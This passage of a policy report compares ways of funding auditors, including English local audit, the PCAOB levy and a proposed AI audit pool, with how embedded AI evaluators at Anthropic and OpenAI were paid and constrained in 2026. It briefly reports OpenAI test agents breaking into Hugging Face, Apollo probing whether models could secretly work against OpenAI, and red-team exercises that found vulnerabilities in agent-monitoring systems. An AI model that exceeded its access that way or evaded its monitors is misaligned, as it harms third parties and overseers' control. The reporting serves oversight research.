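From 1983, a public body called the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of every local authority in England and Wales and set the auditors' fees, according to *What is happening to Local Public Audit in England?* (Murphy and Lakoma, 2025). The government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the Commission, which closed in 2015. Duflo and colleagues overlooked this system when they wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

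The new law allowed councils to choose their own auditors, but nearly all of them joined a national scheme run by a company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA). According to PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026), the company hires audit firms on the councils' behalf and holds the contracts. It also sets the fees. A council in the scheme therefore cannot replace its auditor for being too strict.

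Firms won PSAA's contracts from 2018 with low bids, and fees fell while the work was getting harder. Audits then became increasingly late. Only 1% of local bodies published audited accounts for 2022/23 by the original deadline, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*. Low fees were one of several causes. The government's guidance *Local audit reform* lists a lack of capacity, complicated accounting and audit requirements, and oversight split between several organisations. Low fees probably made the lack of capacity worse, since an audit firm could earn more by sending its staff elsewhere.

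From 2024 the government set legal deadlines for publishing the overdue accounts. Auditors who had not finished had to disclaim an opinion, which cleared the backlog but left the figures unchecked. Timeliness has improved a great deal since then, and by the end of July 2026 auditors had delivered 440 of the 457 opinions due for 2024/25. But PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* warns that after a disclaimer it may take several years before an auditor can give a clean opinion again. In June 2026 the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits central government, disclaimed his opinion on the accounts of the whole UK public sector for the third year running, because he lacked assurance about English councils.

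In April 2026 Parliament passed a law to give England a central body again, the Local Audit Office, which will appoint auditors, manage their contracts and oversee the quality of their work. *Government paves way for much needed local audit office*, a summary by the accountancy institute ICAEW, reports that the office will also set the auditors' code of practice and create a public provider of audits, so it will not have to rely entirely on private firms. According to *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair* (Eichler, 2026), the office should be fully operational by spring 2027.

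The English case shows that independence is of little use to an auditor who cannot do the work. In DeAngelo's terms, keeping councils from choosing their auditors protected the chance that an auditor would report a breach, but the shortage of staff made auditors less likely to discover one. The case is not evidence that independent appointment makes auditors dishonest or lenient.

### Listed companies pay for oversight

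The United States already has a levy that funds the oversight of auditors, but not the audits themselves. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB draws up a yearly budget, which the SEC approves. Listed companies pay most of it through an "accounting support fee", and brokers and dealers pay the rest. The PCAOB divides the listed companies' share in proportion to their market value and exempts the smallest companies.

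Companies have little opportunity to withhold the fee that funds the PCAOB, because an auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a company whose payment is overdue. The audit firms do not pay this fee, so PCAOB inspectors do not have to please them to keep their funding. Congress does not have to approve the money each year, although the SEC can still cut the budget.

### Insurers as the auditor's client

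Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed in 2002 that insurers should choose and pay auditors. A company would insure its investors against losses from false accounts, so the insurer would have to compensate them if the auditor missed a misstatement that caused such losses. The company would publish the premium and the amount of cover. If the premium was high and the cover low, investors would suspect that the insurer did not trust the accounts.

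Suppose a policy covers $500 million, and a basic audit leaves a 0.5% chance that the insurer must pay all of it, for an expected loss of $2.5 million. A more thorough audit that costs $400,000 more and halves that chance would reduce the expected loss by $1.25 million, so the insurer would buy it. A company choosing its own auditor might prefer the cheaper audit.

Ronen's scheme has remained a proposal, and it would be harder to apply to AI because an insurer covers losses only up to the limit of its policy. In the earlier example of a small evaluator, an extra $200,000 of work reduced the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. That work would save an insurer with a $100 million policy only $100,000 on average. The insurer would pay for it only if the policy exceeded $200 million, and insurers might refuse to sell that much cover.

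### An audit pool for six AI developers

Donors support some evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, but a compulsory yearly audit needs a more dependable source of money. Suppose a law required six AI developers to fund a common audit pool of $70 million a year. Six audits cost $50 million, back-checks cost $10 million, and the public body that assigns the auditors spends $5 million on its own staff and keeps $5 million in reserve. Using invented revenues for the six developers, the levy is 0.05% of each one's sales.

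| Developer | Revenue | Levy | Cost of its audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $30 million | $12 million |
| B | $40 billion | $20 million | $12 million |
| C | $20 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| D | $15 billion | $7.5 million | $8 million |
| E | $4 billion | $2 million | $5 million |
| F | $1 billion | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| **Total** | **$140 billion** | **$70 million** | **$50 million** |

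Developer A would pay two and a half times the cost of its own audit and would probably object. But a developer that paid for its own audit would save money whenever the auditor asked fewer questions. The levy also helps smaller developers. F would pay $500,000 instead of $3 million, which would be 0.3% of its revenue.

The assigning body would keep a register of audit firms and the subjects each could handle. For each developer, it would exclude firms that had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, and draw one of the rest at random. The firm would receive a fee set in advance and stay for three years, so that it had time to learn how the developer worked. Two of the six developers would change auditors each year.

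A second firm would repeat 20% of the auditor's tests, chosen at random. As in Gujarat, the auditor would know that back-checks happened but not which tests they would cover. If the second firm spotted 80% of the problems in the tests it repeated, an auditor who hid one problem would have a 16% chance of being caught. An auditor who hid five unrelated problems would have about a 58% chance.

The pool would therefore make a silent auditor more likely to be exposed, and the developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for speaking up. The law would still need to limit consulting work and later jobs with the developer, which could otherwise use them to reward a lenient auditor.

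Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy from Gujarat. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other would say. The body could restrict bonuses to questions with a clear answer, such as whether a required test took place. For evaluations, the developer would have to preserve the version of the model that the first auditor tested, because a back-check on an updated model might give a different result even if the first auditor made no mistake.

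### How the pool could fail

The assigning body could become too friendly with the industry. A and B would supply about 71% of its money, so the law should make the levy compulsory and give them no say in the budget. Random assignment would stop officials from choosing a lenient auditor for a favoured developer, but not from filling the register with lenient firms. A lenient register would be worse than one developer hiring a lenient auditor, because it would weaken all six audits at once. A separate public body could choose the back-checkers, so that one captured institution did not control both the auditors and the back-checkers. Governments may also want to protect a developer they see as important to the economy or to defence. The government's *Local Audit Transition Plan* says England's Local Audit Office will be accountable to ministers, and an AI body on that model would face pressure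 to protect such developers.

Underfunding might be harder to notice, because no developer would complain that its audit was too cheap. Under a fixed levy of 0.05%, the pool would also shrink whenever revenues fell. If A's revenue halved, the levy would raise $55 million, which is $15 million short, and the reserve would cover only $5 million of that. The PCAOB avoids this problem by setting its budget first and then dividing it among those who pay. Under that method, A would pay about $19 million and B's bill would rise from $20 million to about $25 million, keeping the pool at $70 million. The body should also base audit fees on the measured cost of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and pay more when an auditor finds problems that need further investigation.

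A purely random draw could assign an auditor without the necessary expertise. If only two of five registered firms could assess biological risks, a developer whose model posed such risks would have a 60% chance of getting a firm that could not. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. But if one of the two qualified firms also advised that developer, only one would be eligible, and the choice could not be random. The body could then divide the audit, assigning a general firm to review the developer's governance and a specialist or government staff to run the biological tests.

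Finally, assignment and rotation would show trade secrets to more people. Over nine years, each developer would open its files to up to three audit firms and the back-checkers. With six developers and five firms, at least one firm would always be auditing two rivals. Under India's environmental rules, unauthorised disclosure is professional misconduct, and the government can permanently bar an auditor for it. An AI pool could adopt the same rule, keep the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, and forbid individual auditors from moving straight from one developer to its rival. Each of these restrictions would make scarce specialists harder to deploy. The body could also let a developer object to an auditor it had good reason to distrust, but would have to limit objections so that the developer couldn't keep rejecting auditors until it got one it liked.

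## How the first outside evaluators inside AI companies are paid

No pooled fund exists for AI audits, so the companies that admitted outside evaluators in late 2026 settled payment with each one separately. These embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access meant to approach an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12 to admit them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had arrangements with two evaluators and OpenAI with four.

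In the table, "unclear" means that press coverage of the arrangement leaves the point open.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it sees | Who picks staff to interview | Who can redact | What it publishes | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access, with details unsettled in October | Unclear | Anthropic reserves approval of new evaluators' reports | Unclear | Uses Claude heavily and promotes it to businesses |
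| METR at Anthropic | METR, from donations | Tools and systems like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Unclear | Anthropic, in limited categories | Its own assessments, without prior approval | Free access and computing, personal ties |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential material | Two reports | Unclear |
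| METR at OpenAI | METR, from donations | Records and saved versions of one large training run | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential material | Findings after redaction | Free access and computing, personal ties |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential material | Findings after redaction | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Models' inner workings during training | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential material | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main readers | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

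### Anthropic hires a business partner

Anthropic announced on September 18 that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. They would attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test the safeguards. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, although it has said it prefers pooled funding.

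Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and promotes Anthropic's products to businesses under a separate agreement. Anthropic also announced that the two companies had agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs services based on Claude. A damning safety report could lose Accenture sales of those services as well as the evaluation contract, because clients might put off buying them. US financial auditors face limits on the other work they may sell to a company they audit, but no such limits yet apply to AI evaluators.

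NPR asked both companies about this conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the conflict. Still, there is a case for choosing Accenture, because it could survive losing the contract and can hire more people than the nonprofits can.

Evaluators with these business ties would probably not count as "meaningfully independent" under the researchers' letter. The letter came from evaluators, and more than 200 researchers had signed it by October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The signers also wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to AI companies and be safe from retaliation.

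### Who has the last word on a report

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". As late as October 5, both companies were privately asking for strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8.

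Both companies dispute at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. Faculty, the Accenture business that supplies the evaluators, may count as a new firm. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

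The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could be useful to a rival. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But the details a developer most wants to hide are often the ones an outsider needs to judge the risk. Even if a developer redacts them in good faith, readers may be unable to tell whether the evaluator was right.

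### METR refuses fees

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It has chosen a different arrangement from Accenture's. On October 15, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built.

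METR takes no payment for this kind of work and relies on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than five times what it received in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

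By refusing fees, METR removes the most obvious way for a developer to reward it for being lenient. It still depends on developers, or on people close to them, in four other ways.

An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on them for access. It needs permission to study an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, though not to study a model that anyone can download, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models METR has evaluated. Suppose a nonprofit spends $20 million a year, all of it from donors, and half of it on studying one developer's unreleased models. If that developer cut off access, the nonprofit would lose no fees, but it could not continue that $10 million of research, and donors might give less the following year.

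METR has said that this concern affected its work on the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood told Reuters that, apart from those edits, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and that they stood by the findings. They also said that, in making some decisions about drafting and redaction, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. OpenAI did not pay them, so this pressure came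 only from their reliance on developers for access.

Other evaluators have even less bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants a legal mandate for outside evaluations, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

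Developers let METR use their advanced models, which are expensive to run, without paying for all the computing it consumes. METR uses this allowance for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR has disclosed that having free use of models and access to unreleased ones "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The allowance works like a fee paid in kind, but if a developer withdrew it, METR would lose part of its research capacity rather than income.

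Critics who doubt METR's independence point to its origins. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. This shows how small the circle of donors was, but it is weak evidence of influence over METR's work in 2026, because the grants were modest compared with METR's recent commitments and went to the parent organisation before METR became independent. Donors could also push an evaluator the other way, since people who give because they fear AI may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.

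METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It disclosed that some of the people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR responds that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, controls its own methods and now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. A developer that wanted evaluators with no ties might have to accept less capable ones. The ban under discussion on working for two developers at once would protect trade secrets, but it would not stop evaluators from hoping for a later job with the developer they assessed.

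### OpenAI's assessors and Altman's pledge

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It calls them embedded assessors, and each has its own task.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can examine saved versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October.

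Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of such a buyout could matter far more to a small company's owners than any audit fee, although Goodfire's refusal suggests it values its independence.

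Apollo has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can check.

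A stricter rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a safeguard for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that might embarrass it.

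Many researchers say all this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

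OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That access could still be narrow, since an assessor could see a great deal about one training run and nothing about the rest of the company. On these terms, assessors will mostly miss the problems that employees learn about by overhearing them.

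Neither Boise State Public Radio nor Mother Jones reported who pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. Readers would need to know that, as well as the rules on access, to judge the three organizations' independence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, six weeks before it announced the assessors, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's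 intellectual property. The three believe the stated reasons were a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with their letter that advanced models must stay open to monitoring. It gave no specifics, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

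The dismissals could affect evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An evaluator depends on employees to explain records and mention problems that nobody wrote down. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside organisations. If so, even an evaluator with generous access to files might miss what the staff know. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but it was narrower than METR wanted. Korbak regards its terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

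### What the evaluators have found

METR published its main findings on November 5, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The project predated the embedded evaluations and was separate from them, but it shows how METR behaves when it has deep access and takes no fee.

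METR reached one conclusion that was unfavourable to Anthropic. It compared the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and her own reading was that Anthropic appeared already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

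Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, so METR could not publish its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that he agreed with many of them.

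The report may not have hurt Anthropic much, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding that a product was unsafe to sell would have been a harder test of whether Anthropic would let METR publish freely.

In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had found several. Both developers later gave METR further work or deeper access, which is some evidence against the fear that evaluators who report problems will not be let back in. The evidence is limited, because a developer has its own reasons to want flaws in its monitoring found, and turning METR away in the autumn of 2026 would have drawn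 attention.

These findings all come from an evaluator that refuses fees, so they provide little evidence about whether an evaluator that Anthropic pays, such as Accenture, would be equally frank. Apollo's four months at OpenAI continue into 2027.

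## What mandatory audits cost and who bears the cost

OpenAI and Anthropic could choose how much to spend on the evaluators they admitted in 2026, and METR charged them nothing. A developer required by law to hire an auditor has less control over the bill. Public companies have had to hire auditors for decades, so their costs give some idea of what AI developers can expect. The auditor's fee is the most visible cost, but companies also spend staff time preparing for the audit, and some change how they raise money so that they stay exempt.

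### What companies pay their auditors

Companies listed in the United States disclose their audit fees in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. According to Apple's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Apple paid Ernst & Young $24.7 million for audit work in fiscal 2025. The fee covered the accounts, internal controls over financial reporting, reviews of quarterly figures and audit work for other official filings. It was about 0.006% of Apple's annual revenue of roughly $400 billion.

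Small companies pay far more for audits relative to their revenue than large ones do. In the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) comparison reported by Fox News. The SEC had postponed the audit of internal controls for the smallest companies, so most of this gap must have come from the ordinary audit of the accounts. Even for a tiny client, an auditor has to plan the work, learn the business and have a second partner review the file.

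Listed companies also pay the fee that funds the PCAOB. A PCAOB board member, writing for the Cato Institute, complains that the PCAOB can charge more than 8,400 companies and has little reason to economise. Its budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025, and the 9% cut for 2026 reversed only part of that. The board member also argues that audit firms pass the cost of complying with new PCAOB standards on to their clients.

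### The work companies do themselves

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) divides the internal cost of Section 404 into staff, technology and travel. Employees or consultants must write down each control, test it and keep the evidence. In a 2013 survey, auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies spent on Section 404. The survey may have understated the total, because few companies record the hours employees spend finding documents and answering an auditor's questions.

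Internal compliance costs rise with company size, but much more slowly than revenue. In 2023, the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed more than 500 people at companies that comply with the Act. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Costs also rose with the number of locations, from an average of about $700,000 for companies with one location to $1.6 million for those with ten or more.

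### Why Section 404(b) became cheaper

Since 2004, companies whose outside investors hold shares with a market value of at least $75 million (the "public float") have needed an auditor's opinion on their controls. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that, between 2004 and 2007, audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company became subject to this rule and by about 8% at companies already subject to it.

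Much of the expense came from the PCAOB's instructions to auditors. Under its 2004 standard, auditors tested many controls and also gave an opinion on how management had assessed them. In 2007, the PCAOB replaced that standard, dropping the opinion on management's assessment and telling auditors to start with the accounts most likely to contain a material error, then test the controls that protect those accounts. An auditor could spend less time on petty cash, for example, and more on how the company records its sales. Auditors could also rely more on tests by the company's own staff.

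Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, told a House committee that the new standard and the SEC's guidance would lower costs for small companies. According to Accounting Today, he opposed giving them another delay. The SEC delayed the requirement for an auditor's opinion again, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with a float below $75 million, so Cox's forecast was never tested on most of the companies it covered.

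Costs did fall for larger companies. GAO reported in 2013 that the cost of the auditor's opinion had declined since 2004 for companies of all sizes. The new standard probably contributed, but companies were also getting better at the work. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies, cites a 2013 study of corporate insiders that found costs declined steadily as companies gained experience.

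The proposal also cites estimates of what Section 404(b) costs, including those in a study by SEC staff and in academic papers by Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon and by Ge, Koester and McVay.

| Estimate | What it counts | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff, 2009 | Audit fees, outside help and staff time in the first year | $759,000 |
| Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017 | Added audit fees per year | About $100,000 |
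| Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017 | Added audit fees per year, at companies worth less than $300 million | $73,165 |
| SEC, 2019 | All costs of the auditor's opinion per year | $210,000 |
| GAO, 2025 | Median rise in audit fees in the year a company lost its exemption | $219,000 |

The $219,000 increase GAO found was a 13% rise, much smaller than the jump of more than 50% in the early years. The samples differ, and GAO's 98 companies do not represent all public companies, but a decline fits the other evidence. It may be partly because ordinary audits now include more work on controls, which leaves less to add when the exemption ends. GAO also found a median rise of $80,000 in the year before the exemption ends, because some companies ask their auditor for a practice run.

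Some companies say costs are rising again. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while its audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB for demanding more. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. In GAO's sample, fees did not change significantly between 2019 and 2023.

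AI audits could also be expensive at first. The auditing standards for the Illinois audit are unsettled, so an auditor may do too much testing to protect itself, as many did under the 2004 standard, or too little to win the contract with a low bid. A cost estimate made before the standard exists is therefore unlikely to be accurate.

### Exempt companies and companies that stay small

Whether a company needs the auditor's opinion now depends on its public float, its revenue and how recently it listed its shares.

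| Company | Auditor's opinion on controls |
|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | Exempt |
| Float from $75 million to below $700 million, revenue below $100 million | Exempt |
| Float from $75 million to below $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required |
| Float of $700 million or more | Required |
| "Emerging growth company" with revenue below $1.235 billion | Exempt for up to five years after listing |

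All of these companies must still assess their own controls. The SEC added the revenue test in 2020, mainly for companies such as biotechnology firms that can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for years before they sell anything. A representative of one such firm told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

A threshold gives companies just below it a reason to stay below it. Suppose a company with a float of $70 million needs $10 million for a new factory. If it sells shares, it will cross the $75 million line and pay perhaps $219,000 more for its audit. If borrowing costs $150,000 a year more than selling shares, not counting the audit, the company will save money by borrowing, even though the debt makes it more fragile.

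Economists look for this behaviour by counting companies on either side of the threshold. If unusually many are just below it, some are probably staying there deliberately. The SEC cites two studies that found such bunching, one by Peter Iliev (2010), who compared companies on either side of the $75 million threshold, and one by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009). More recent research covering 1992 to 2018 found bunching at three thresholds and concluded that companies stayed below them mainly by using debt instead of shares.

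Dhammika Dharmapala (2022) found that bunching below $75 million was more common from 2003 to 2009 and almost disappeared over the next six years. The auditor's opinion may have become cheap enough that companies no longer found it worth avoiding. But the exemption became permanent in 2010, which should have made staying small more attractive, so if falling costs explain the change, the fall must have been large.

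Companies can also avoid the rule by leaving the stock market. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported in the Act's early years that higher costs had led more small companies to go private, according to Fox News. Representative Ann Wagner, who chairs the House subcommittee on capital markets, said at a recent hearing that companies should not have to plan their fundraising around avoiding "a duplicative audit" (PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*). But Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, notes that several good studies attribute the decline in small listings mainly to what institutional investors want to buy and the advantages of being part of a larger company (2026).

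Exemptions based on size may also fail to address some of the burden. In written testimony to Congress, the accounting researchers Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) argued that financial regulation has important indirect costs that do not necessarily depend on company size.

### What the exemptions cost investors

Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to get an auditor's opinion on their controls in 2024, according to the SEC. Most managers evidently think the opinion costs their company more than it is worth. But managers have little reason to count the benefits to others, such as investors who trust the whole market more because most companies have had their controls checked. Some managers may also decline because they don't want their controls examined.

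Some evidence suggests that the opinion helps the company itself. In one study of companies that had disclosed a weakness in their controls, the return that investors demanded on the shares fell by about 1.5 percentage points around the time the auditor gave a clean opinion. On shares worth $100 million, that is $1.5 million a year, far more than most estimates of the fee. But these companies had also fixed their controls, so the drop can't all be attributed to the auditor.

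The smallest companies may be better off without the rule. Ivy Xiying Zhang (2007) studied what happened when the SEC postponed it. Small companies that got a longer delay gained 1.3% in market value compared with those that got a shorter one. That would be about $290,000 for the median company in her full sample of small companies, which was worth $22 million. She found no significant difference among larger companies, whose median value was $509 million.

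Evidence on the accuracy of accounts is mixed. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 4% of emerging growth companies had to make a material correction to their accounts each year, compared with 1.5% of the largest companies, according to SEC figures in the GAO report. But emerging growth companies are young, and young companies make more mistakes anyway. Among other companies, those with a float below $75 million corrected their accounts about as often (2.5%) as mid-sized companies that had the auditor's opinion (2.7%).

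The SEC's 2020 exemption allows a better comparison because it put companies of similar size under different rules. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues found no significant decline in the quality of the newly exempt companies' accounts, or in the weaknesses their managers reported. The study covers only the first few years, and controls that an auditor has recently tested may take longer to deteriorate.

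Auditors also miss many problems when they examine controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors gave the other 66% a favourable opinion, then revised it after the problem became public. An AI auditor with a similar record would warn early of one serious failure in three, and the public would have to decide whether that was worth the cost.

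### The SEC's proposal to exempt most companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to raise the main threshold for the auditor's opinion to a public float of $2 billion. A company would also have to file public reports for five years, up from one, before the requirement could apply to it. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need the opinion, would no longer have to get one. At GAO's median of $219,000, they would together save roughly $350 million a year. The savings could be higher because most of these companies are larger than the ones GAO studied.

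The SEC argues that investors would lose little. The companies still subject to every requirement would hold about 93.5% of the market's public float, and many of the newly exempt ones have analysts and large shareholders watching them. The SEC concedes that some companies might keep their public float just below $2 billion to stay exempt.

Georgiev objects that the five-year wait would exempt some very large businesses. GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, separated from General Electric too recently to have reported on its own for five years. It already gets the auditor's opinion but would be free to stop getting it.

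The public comment period closed in July. According to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, the comments focused on the $2 billion threshold, the wider exemption from Section 404(b) and the five-year wait. The SEC could adopt a final rule as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*.

If Anthropic listed its shares, current rules would soon require it to get an auditor's opinion on its financial controls, because its revenue is far too high for it to count as an emerging growth company. If the SEC adopts its proposal, Anthropic could go without that opinion for five years. The Illinois audit could then give a developer's safety controls more outside scrutiny than federal rules required for its financial controls. The proposal would also weaken Zhang's plan to extend Section 404 to AI safety, unless Congress wrote a separate rule for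 developers.

### Whether AI is making audits cheaper

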